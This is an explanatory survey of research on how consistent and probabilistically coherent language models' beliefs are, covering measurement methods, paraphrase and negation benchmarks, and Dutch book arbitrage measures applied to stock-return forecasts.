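# Local consistency and global incoherence in the beliefs of language models

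## What it means for a language model's beliefs to be consistent

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting how a given text continues. It can give consistent answers within one conversation, then contradict them in the next or when someone rewords the question. Researchers describe this as incoherence in the model's beliefs, but it is not obvious that a text predictor has beliefs, or that they should agree with each other if it does.

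### Training, weights and context

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of computations called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next, which is high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". To write a longer text, the software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

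These probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. During pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Any information the weights hold about Louisiana is there because it helped with prediction, not because someone entered it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of texts or on ratings. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely.

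Once training ends, the weights stay the same until the developers train the model again. The model's only other source of information is its context: the instructions, the conversation so far and any reasoning it has written out before answering. Two conversations with the same model share only the weights. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of previous prompts. Some products seem to remember their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists memory among the tools that developers attach to a model. Such a tool puts stored notes back into the context. Without one, a model that told somebody on Monday that Ana is taller than Ben has no record of it on Tuesday, so if it gives the same answer again, the agreement comes from the weights.

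### Beliefs and how researchers read them off

In research on language models, "belief" usually means what a model treats as true, to the extent that this helps predict its answers and choices. Using the word this way implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of this kind, under which a model believes a statement if it consistently affirms it when asked.

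Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its responses. They took 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, and gave models 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked for a probability in some form and thirteen for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all the responses to a case depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" decision rose with that number. For the most capable models, a value inferred from the probability responses predicted the decisions well, and a value inferred from the decisions predicted the probability responses well. These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. For strong models, then, one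 degree of belief is a good summary of how they respond to a single yes-or-no unknown.

A model's degree of belief in a statement, usually called its credence, is the probability it gives that statement. The simplest way to find it is to ask the model for a number. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, this number alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

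Anyone who can see the next-token probabilities has another route. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to ask "Is it the case that p?" and to add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed"), then those of all the ways of dissenting. The credence is the share of assent:

credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))

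If a model assents to p with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and evades the question with probability 0.2, its credence in p is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The formula does not force the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, because the credence in not-p comes from a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues leave this open on purpose, so that researchers can check whether a model's credences add up to 1, as a rational believer's should.

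Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or infer its belief from choices, such as which side of a bet it takes. A third method is to train a probe, a small separate program that sorts statements into true and false using only the numbers inside the model as it processes them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe some probes that were right on over 80 per cent of a set of common facts, but on only 40 to 60 per cent once the set included sentences with "not" in them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a truth probe may be detecting likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Two incompatible readings from a probe may therefore come from an error in the probe, not an inconsistency in the model's beliefs.

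The methods often disagree. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, note that a model can express 80 per cent confidence in an answer either by giving the answer a probability of 0.8 or by giving a probability of 1 to the answer followed by "I am 80% sure of it". In an example from *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024), a model was asked which body of water has the fewest plants and animals. It gave "glacier" an output probability of 0.99 but then rated itself "not certain", which counts as 0.20 on the paper's scale.

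Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, showed a small model 1,200 arguments, half of them made invalid by a single edit, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered YES every time. It still answered mostly YES when they negated the question, so its stated answers contradicted each other. Yet when they paired valid arguments with invalid ones, the model's output scores leaned further towards YES for the valid argument in 89 per cent of pairs, and a probe told the two apart in 96 per cent. The model always answered YES because all the scores lay on the YES side of the cut-off. Shifting the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Since most of the error comes from a bias towards one word, it would be odd to attribute 600 false beliefs about logic to this model.

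Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, see no consensus on the best method and use several. That seems right, and a contradiction that appears under only one method deserves some suspicion.

### Logic, probability and action

Logical consistency applies to full beliefs, and a set of them is consistent if all could be true together. Ward and colleagues tested it with triples such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model fails the test if it affirms the first two statements but denies the third. Probabilistic coherence applies to credences, or degrees of belief, which must obey the rules of probability. For example, a model with a credence of 0.7 in rain must have a credence of 0.3 in no rain. Neither property guarantees accuracy, since a model could believe that the earth is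 flat and still have perfectly coherent beliefs.

Consistency between belief and action is a separate requirement, since a model might state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what this consistency requires without assuming that they knew the model's goals. They asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and for a decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. As the stated probability rises, choices should move towards the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The stated probability should also reflect all the information the decision uses. Suppose a model states 30 per cent for each of a hundred patients and recommends treatment for some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions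 used information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found omitted information of this kind, though little of it in the strongest models.

Other studies found less consistency between models' credences and their actions. Pal and colleagues had models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation bet on open forecasting questions after showing them the market's odds. No model bet in the direction its own credence implied more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models mostly bet the other way. The models largely chose the same directions under two different payoff rules, so their bets followed a consistent pattern, but a different one from their credences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found models that could often state their uncertainty accurately but still acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties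 were severe.

### Local and global

The statements "Ana is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cleo" and "Cleo is taller than Ana" cannot all be true, because the first two imply that Ana is taller than Cleo. Any two of them can be true together, though. Suppose three people, in separate conversations, each ask a model about a different pair, and the model gives these three statements as its answers. Someone would have to compare all three conversations to find the contradiction, because each answer is consistent on its own and with either of the others.

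Local consistency is agreement among the few statements that appear together or are checked together. Global coherence means that all of a model's answers, across contexts, could be true together or fit one probability distribution. The three statements about height are locally consistent because any two of them can be true together, but globally incoherent because all three cannot. The same applies to credences. Since at most two of the statements can be true, coherent credences in them add up to at most 2. A model with a credence of 0.9 in each has a total of 2.7, which is incoherent, although credences of 0.9 in any two of them are coherent.

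Checking pairs cannot expose such a conflict, and checking every subset is infeasible because 30 statements make 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and over a billion subsets. Researchers therefore have to sample. By this standard, the blackbird triples are a local test, and so are Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts. Those prompts vary widely in wording but concern one patient at a time, so they do not test whether the model's beliefs about that patient fit its beliefs about kidneys. A single failure can refute global coherence, but no feasible number of passes can establish it.

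### What only looks like a contradiction

The software that runs a language model picks tokens partly by chance, so the model can give different outputs for identical inputs. If its credence that Ana is taller than Ben is 0.6, it may well answer "no" four times in ten. The yeses and noes then express the same credence. Written reasoning adds more variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked several times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. The same model can therefore reach different credences by chance in two conversations that ask the same question.

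A model's answers may also differ because it was given different evidence. If one user mentions that Ben has grown ten centimetres since spring, the answer should change. Hase and colleagues stress that the right response to evidence depends on background beliefs, which testers seldom check, so a conclusion that looks irrational to a tester can be reasonable given what else the model believes. Smolin and Wilder observe that a model may turn down a bet its stated probability favours because it is averse to risk. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that questions with known right answers make it hard to separate consistency from skill at the task.

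A model's answers can conflict even when the evidence is the same and there are enough samples to average out chance. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) measured certainty and consistency separately and found models that were certain but inconsistent. They gave nearly the same answer every time to one form of a question and a different answer to another form, which chance cannot explain.

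### Whether coherence is a fair demand

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether an incoherent language model is more like a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, or a toaster, which is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it.

The argument that norms of coherence don't apply to a language model, any more than to a toaster, starts from pre-training. Pre-training teaches a model to match its training text, and text from the internet often contradicts itself. A model with contradictory beliefs may therefore have learned its material well, and making it coherent would require it to learn that material less well. People differ because their evidence, even when it conflicts, is about a world that contains no contradictions.

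One reply is that the texts describe that same world. Writers may disagree about Ana's height, but she has only one, so a model that reconstructs what they were writing about should not include the circle of three. Hofweber and colleagues do not think this is enough for a model that has only been pre-trained. Such a model might well form a picture of the world, because that is an efficient way to predict text. But if a false and simpler picture predicted the text better, training would favour it, and by the standard of training this would not be a mistake.

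Their own answer relies on fine-tuning. When raters reward truthful answers, tracking the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. This requires consistency, because contradictory statements cannot all be true. For credences, they use a proof by the philosopher James Joyce, who scores a set of credences by its squared distance from the truth. A credence of 0.7 in both "Ana is taller than Ben" and its denial has a penalty of 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each have a penalty of 0.50 in either case. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty whatever the facts are. Dutch book arguments, about bets that lose money whatever happens, also support coherence.

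This argument is persuasive about what a truthful model should be like, but weaker as a description of actual models. Raters reward what they take to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also leaves much of the pre-training in place, so the model is expected both to be coherent and to match its texts. An observer who finds a contradiction cannot tell whether the model failed at coherence or correctly learned contradictory texts. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. Ward and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that the fine-tuned version of one Mistral model was no more coherent on the blackbird triples than the version without fine-tuning. However, that fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions, which is not the same as rewarding truth.

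Hase and colleagues raise a different kind of doubt. A model may be closer to a simulator of the many authors it learned from, who disagree, or to a database whose contradictions are the responsibility of the people who built it. Even for an agent with its own beliefs, perfect coherence would be a poor goal if pursuing it left no effort for anything else. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats coherence as a matter of degree and departures from it as something to study, which does not require deciding how coherent models ought to be. The three people who asked about Ana, Ben and Cleo still have a practical problem, because at least one of them has a wrong answer and they cannot tell from their own conversations who does.

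## Contradictions when the same question is reworded

A consistency benchmark compares a model's answers across separate conversations, which is the only way to find contradictions like the one about Ana, Ben and Cleo. Researchers write a family of questions whose answers constrain each other, ask the model each question separately, and score the answers individually and as a family. In the simplest families, all the questions mean the same thing, so they should all get the same answer.

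### How to score a family

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early benchmark of this kind for models such as BERT that fill in a missing word. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its channel. A model that completes "Seinfeld premiered on" with NBC and "Seinfeld originally aired on" with ABC contradicts itself, whichever channel is right.

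ParaRel has three scores. Accuracy is the share of facts the model gets right with one standard pattern. Consistency is the share of pairs of patterns that produce the same answer, right or wrong. The strictest score counts a fact only if the model gets it right with every pattern. Suppose there are five patterns, and the model answers NBC to four of them and ABC to the fifth. Six of the ten pairs agree, so for this fact consistency is 60 per cent and the strictest score is zero.

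BERT-large had an accuracy of 48.1 per cent, a consistency of 61.1 per cent and a strict score of only 29.5 per cent. More than a third of what it appeared to know therefore depended on the wording. Elazar and colleagues also scored a dummy program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, for example by naming the same city as everyone's birthplace. Its answers were perfectly consistent, and 23.1 per cent of them were correct.

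### Negations and contrapositives

Newer models are far more accurate than BERT, but their accuracy on one wording is still a poor guide to the others. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions each, 1,750 in all, for a benchmark called CRTBench. The first question in one family gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining now, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other four questions change it in these ways:

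- The contrapositive replaces the rule with an equivalent one: if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining.
- Double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- A negation flip asks whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer changes from "yes" to "no".
- A rewording in the passive voice ("Is the ground made wet?") leaves the logic alone and serves as a control.

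Some families use other logical rewritings, such as swapping a statement about "all" for an equivalent one about "none". The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and a family counted as consistent only if all five answers were correct. The table gives the results in per cent. The last three columns show how often a model was consistent between the original question and one type of rewording.

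| Model | Original question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
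| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

The family score requires correct answers, so it measures accuracy as well as agreement. A model that gave the same wrong answer five times would count as inconsistent. This has little effect on GPT-5.4-mini's score. The model failed 139 families but got the original question wrong in only about four, so in at least 135 it answered the original correctly but got an equivalent or opposite question wrong.

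Random, independent errors cannot explain so many failures. If GPT-5.4-mini had a 98.9 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get all five right in 0.989⁵, or 94.6 per cent, of families. It got all five right in 60.3 per cent, so the errors must cluster in particular rewordings. The published percentages imply about 80 failures on contrapositives and 54 on double negations, against about 29 on everything else. These two types make up less than half of the rewordings but over four-fifths of the failures. The same calculation predicts 93.2 per cent for o4-mini, which did better, suggesting that its few errors tended to fall in the same families.

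A setting that makes the models reason at length before answering helped unevenly. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3 to 85.4 per cent but left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 86.6 per cent, because two large changes cancelled out. GPT-5.4 improved from 50 to 94 per cent on families built from stacked negations, but fell from 92 to 20 per cent on families about "all" and "some". In the "all" and "some" families, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen marked all of these answers wrong and see them as excessive caution. If some of the questions move from "all" to "some", though, a strict logician might agree with the model, since "all unicorns are white" can be true when there are no unicorns. Even so, the model was inconsistent. It gave this answer to 38 of the 50 double negations but only 24 of the 50 original questions, so it treated the two differently in at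 least 14 families.

Telling the models to think step by step changed almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by 1.4 points, and GPT-5.4's did not change. The questions come from templates, and few people would ask one like "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" CRTBench therefore shows which logical operations lead to contradictions, but not how often users encounter them.

### Ordinary paraphrase

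Plain rewording had little effect in the passive-voice control, with scores between 94 and 100 per cent, but the question about rain contains everything the model needs to answer it. Rewording reduces consistency more when the model has to recall a fact from its weights.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 series. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and two automatic checks removed any paraphrases that changed the meaning. The researchers also switched off random sampling, so chance in picking tokens could not explain differences between the answers.

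Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. The researchers graded each answer to a factual question as right, wrong or declined, and each answer to a mathematics problem as right or wrong. In the worst cases, the answers in 47 per cent of paraphrase sets did not all get the same grade. This figure includes sets that mixed only wrong answers and refusals. The small model Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its majority answer across the paraphrases also scored 16.9 per cent, even though the grade had changed on 23 per cent of the questions, because any right answers lost through rewording were balanced by others gained.

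Faghih and colleagues therefore also report the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording and the share it gets right under all of them. The first score includes lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts, so it overstates what they take it to measure, which is knowledge the model has but cannot reliably retrieve. In one of their experiments, models wrote several paraphrases of a question before answering it. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, because it declined to answer much less often. Some of the gain in correct answers probably came from this greater willingness to guess.

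A stronger model does better even against paraphrases designed to make it fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but produce wrong answers. They tested the rewordings only on questions that the tested model had first answered correctly. A single rewording made GPT-5 fail on 4 to 10 per cent of questions, depending on the question set and the paraphrasing model. When five rewordings were tried, at least one made it fail on 12 to 26 per cent of questions, compared with 71 to 87 per cent for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Some of these failures are to be expected, since lucky guesses counted as correct first answers.

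Moral judgements have so far looked stable too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested models from five families, including GPT-5.5, on ten pairs of reworded scenarios. The models gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten of the pairs, but a test this small can detect only severe instability.

These findings fit together if wording matters most where a model's knowledge is weak. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on 30 per cent of the paraphrase sets from SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual questions on which it was right only 38 per cent of the time. It did so on 8 per cent of the sets from competition mathematics, where it was right 94 per cent of the time. In 2021, BERT-large was likewise more consistent on facts it got right with at least one phrasing (65 per cent) than on facts it never got right (48 per cent).

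### Different questions about the same information

Paraphrases test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Beliefs also have to be consistent across different questions, like the three comparisons of height. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models which of two items came first in time, or which of two American cities or states lay further east or north. They asked about every pair in sets of 20 to 51 items, in both orders.

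Lin and colleagues scored the answers by drawing an arrow for each one, for example from the earlier item to the later. If the answers are consistent, the items can be arranged in a line so that every arrow points forward. If some answers form a circle, like that of Ana, Ben and Cleo, at least one arrow points backward however the items are arranged. The inconsistency score is the smallest possible number of backward arrows divided by the number of pairs. Finding the best order takes too long for large sets, so they used an approximate one, and their scores are upper limits.

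This score does not depend on whether the answers are true. On the three lists of dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1 and 10 per cent, GPT-4o between 1 and 14, and o4-mini between 4 and 15. All three scored below 2 per cent on the map. Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-16B, scored between 82 and 90 per cent on which places lay further east, which is about what random guessing would produce. Since each pair comes up twice, random guessing gives about as many backward arrows as there are pairs, and a favourable order reduces this only a little.

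Lin and colleagues also gave the models ten facts about an 11-person family and asked for all the other relationships. These facts determine every answer, so the inconsistency score here is the error rate, which was 2 per cent for o4-mini, 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the errors were also contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 called the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

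True answers always agree with each other, because they describe one world. Mistakes are therefore a better test of whether a model's answers come from a single picture of the world. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes across different phrasings of a prompt, and even across languages. But it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. A model with this pattern might always give Ana's height as 170 centimetres and Ben's as 175, in French as well as English, but answer that Ana is taller when asked to compare them. Wolfram and Schein conclude that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single model of the world.

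This seems to conflict with Faghih and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's results varied on 34 per cent of the SimpleQA paraphrase sets. However, GPT-4o declined to answer about half of those questions, so the variation may often be between answering and declining, not between two different answers.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that a model may write a correct proof and then reject it when asked separately to check it. Models also flagged an error in one proof but ignored the same error in another. A paraphrase benchmark would miss contradictions like these because writing a proof and checking it are different requests.

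### Whether stable answers are more likely to be true

If a model's answers vary most where its knowledge is weak, stability could help to identify the answers worth trusting. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this with a measure they call cross-contextual consistency. They leave the question alone and put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic in front of it. Before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they mention that many tourists visited a castle at the weekend. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and compare the two sets:

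consistency = 1 − distance(answers without the sentences, answers with them)

The distance runs from 0 to 1. A model that answers "yes" six times in ten under both conditions has a distance of 0 and is perfectly consistent. The measure therefore does not count chance variation as a change of belief, but a model can be highly consistent without being sure of its answer.

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and another ten models on one of the six. They measured how often a correct answer had a higher consistency score than an incorrect one, where 50 per cent would be chance. On simple arithmetic problems the figure was 92 per cent, against 86 per cent for the usual method of repeating the same question and counting how often the answers agree. On SimpleQA it was 82 per cent, against 79 per cent. The models' stated confidence did no better than chance on either benchmark.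 On high-school statistics, the consistency score reached only 60 per cent. The models gave stable wrong answers to many of those questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions, and the score can't distinguish a stable wrong answer from a stable correct one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, looked at the facts surrounding an answer. They took 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions for each. For the fact that Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, these might cover the rest of his career. They score a fact as follows:

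neighbourhood consistency = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. If the model always gets the main question and seven of eight related questions right, and gets the eighth right half the time, the score is 0.5^(1/8), or about 0.92. If it never gets the eighth right, the score is zero.

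This score predicts whether a model will keep giving a correct answer when the context is misleading. Xu and colleagues selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading material, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent. In further tests, they showed several models other speakers who gave or hinted at a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy dropped by 16 per cent on the third of facts with the highest neighbourhood scores and by 26 per cent on the third with the lowest. For a reasoning version of Qwen3, the drops were 11 and 23 per cent.

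The score measures how much the model knows about a topic more than how well its beliefs agree, because it counts correct answers to the related questions. It is also unclear how firmly a model should hold its beliefs, since some loss of confidence may be reasonable when several speakers contradict it.

### Consistency without commitment

A model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, demonstrated this with 204 logic problems. For each one they asked two questions: whether the premises imply the conclusion, and whether they imply its opposite. From the model's output scores they calculated the probability of "yes" to each question, and added the two together. They call this sum the commitment score:

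commitment = p(yes to the conclusion) + p(yes to its opposite)

contradiction = the excess of commitment over 1, or zero if there is none

Consistent premises cannot imply both a conclusion and its opposite, so a model is incoherent if the probabilities it gives to the two add up to more than 1. But a model that gives both a low probability gets a contradiction score of zero, even if it has not understood the problem. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average contradiction of the four small models in the main test, at 0.025, but it committed to "true" or "false" on only 7.4 per cent of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79.4 per cent and contradicted itself on every problem, with an average commitment of 1.70.

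Refusing to choose is correct for some of the problems, where the right answer is "uncertain" because the premises imply neither the conclusion nor its opposite. But Qwen2.5-3B refused to choose on over nine-tenths of the problems of each kind, whether the right answer was "true", "false" or "uncertain", so its refusals did not track whether the premises settled the question.

Mohammad and Hasan propose reporting the contradiction score together with coverage (the share of problems on which the model commits to an answer) and accuracy on those problems. They count a model as committed if one of the two probabilities is at least 0.6 and exceeds the other by at least 0.1. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 80 per cent of its committed answers, but there were only about 15 of them. TinyLlama was right on 35 per cent of its committed answers.

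Checking that a model answers every question would not be enough. The dummy program in ParaRel answers every question and never contradicts itself, but it is usually wrong. CRTBench requires all five answers to be correct, so a model can't pass by declining to answer or by giving consistent answers without knowing the facts. However, this rule also counts every stable error as an inconsistency.

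## Probabilities that do not fit together

A consistency score for yes-or-no answers counts every contradiction equally, but with probabilities, the size of the conflict matters too. Credences in rain and no rain that add up to 1.01 break the same rule as credences that add up to 1.5, but the first error would hardly ever affect a decision. Imaginary bets can be used to measure the error across any number of related questions at once.

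### Dutch books

Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the statement should be as willing to buy the ticket for 60 cents as to sell it, which makes 60 cents their fair price. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the believer's fair prices that loses them money whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give a simple case with two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. A believer with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in these outcomes pays $1.10 for the two tickets and gets $1 back.

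The circle of three heights works the same way. A model with a credence of 0.9 in each of the three statements about Ana, Ben and Cleo would pay $2.70 for three tickets, each worth $1 if its statement is true. At most two of the statements can be true, so the model would get back at most $2.

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person's credences rate as fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Credences in a finite collection of events fit some probability distribution if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. Looking for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of whether credences fit together. The test does not require anyone to know which events happen, so it also applies to questions about the future.

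Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of credences is. They imagine a trader who bets against the model at the model's own prices. Their measure, the arbitrage profit, is the largest profit this trader can guarantee per unit staked:

arbitrage profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

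Here pᵢ is the model's credence in event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets on that event that the trader buys, or sells if bᵢ is negative. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, so each ticket the trader buys gains Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ. The sum is the trader's total profit in outcome j. The minimum over outcomes is the trader's worst-case profit, and the maximum over bets is the highest worst-case profit the trader can get. The stakes are limited because a trader with a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling every bet.

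The arbitrage profit equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set, where "distance" means the largest gap on any single event. This can be proved with a game between the trader and an opponent who assigns a probability to every outcome and tries to keep the trader's expected profit low. The opponent's probabilities are always coherent. If the opponent moves first, the trader does best by putting the whole stake on the event where the model's credence differs most from the opponent's probability, and the expected profit is the size of that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent set that makes this gap smallest, so the expected profit equals the distance. If the trader moves first, the opponent makes the trader's worst outcome certain, so the expected profit is the arbitrage profit given by the formula above. By the minimax theorem, the expected profit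 is the same whoever moves first, so the arbitrage profit equals the distance.

In the heights example, the trader sells a third of a ticket on each statement, collects 90 cents and pays out at most 67, for a guaranteed profit of 0.23 per unit staked. The nearest coherent credence in each statement is two-thirds, which is also 0.23 away from 0.9.

Andrews and Sarkar give a real example involving a stock's next-day return divided by the typical size of its daily movements. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that this number would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. At these probabilities, a trader buys a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. If the number falls in the range, the trader's holding on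 one of the two parts pays exactly what the trader owes, and if it falls outside, nobody pays anything. The trader keeps 0.0111 in either case.

The arbitrage profit accounts for every constraint among the chosen events, unlike a check of pairs or triples. Computing it is quick when the events distinguish few outcomes but can become infeasible when they distinguish very many.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

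For their experiments, Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each, for a total of 100 stock-days. They showed models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked about the next return. Cutoffs at −1, 0 and 1 split the scale into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session, as if each came from a different user. Answers were given to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

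GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six of them. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, almost 100 times as much. On a typical stock-day, any coherent forecast would differ from Mistral's answers by about 20 percentage points on at least one question. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

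The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average squared error ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because nobody can predict daily stock returns well. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to test what affects the incoherence. It grew when questions linked two stocks or two days. For example, adding 16 questions about where both of two stocks would land raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024. New questions can never lower this profit, because the trader is free to ignore them, so the researchers also compared sets of the same size. In the linked sets, four joint events together made up one range of the first stock, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to four different ranges, so no such sum had to match. The profit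 was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets with two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison with two days. This does not mean that the model answered linked questions less carefully, because answers that are equally far off give the trader more to exploit when more constraints connect them.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, raising incoherence to as much as about ten times its original level. The researchers added short notes from the person who requested the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Coherence fell most when the person said they were optimistic about the stock, or when they admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

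A remark like the last one could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards 0.7. For example, moving credences of 0.2 in an event and 0.8 in its opposite a tenth of the way to 0.7 would make them 0.25 and 0.79, which add up to 1.04. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that someone's optimism might be real evidence about a stock, but credences updated on evidence should still be coherent. Relevant information did not always improve coherence. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but a news headline about the company made the model much less coherent, as did instructions to count the past returns in each range and adjust the proportions by judgement.

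Random token sampling explains little of this incoherence. When the researchers asked each question five times, the model gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of them, and averaging the five answers made the forecasts only slightly more coherent.

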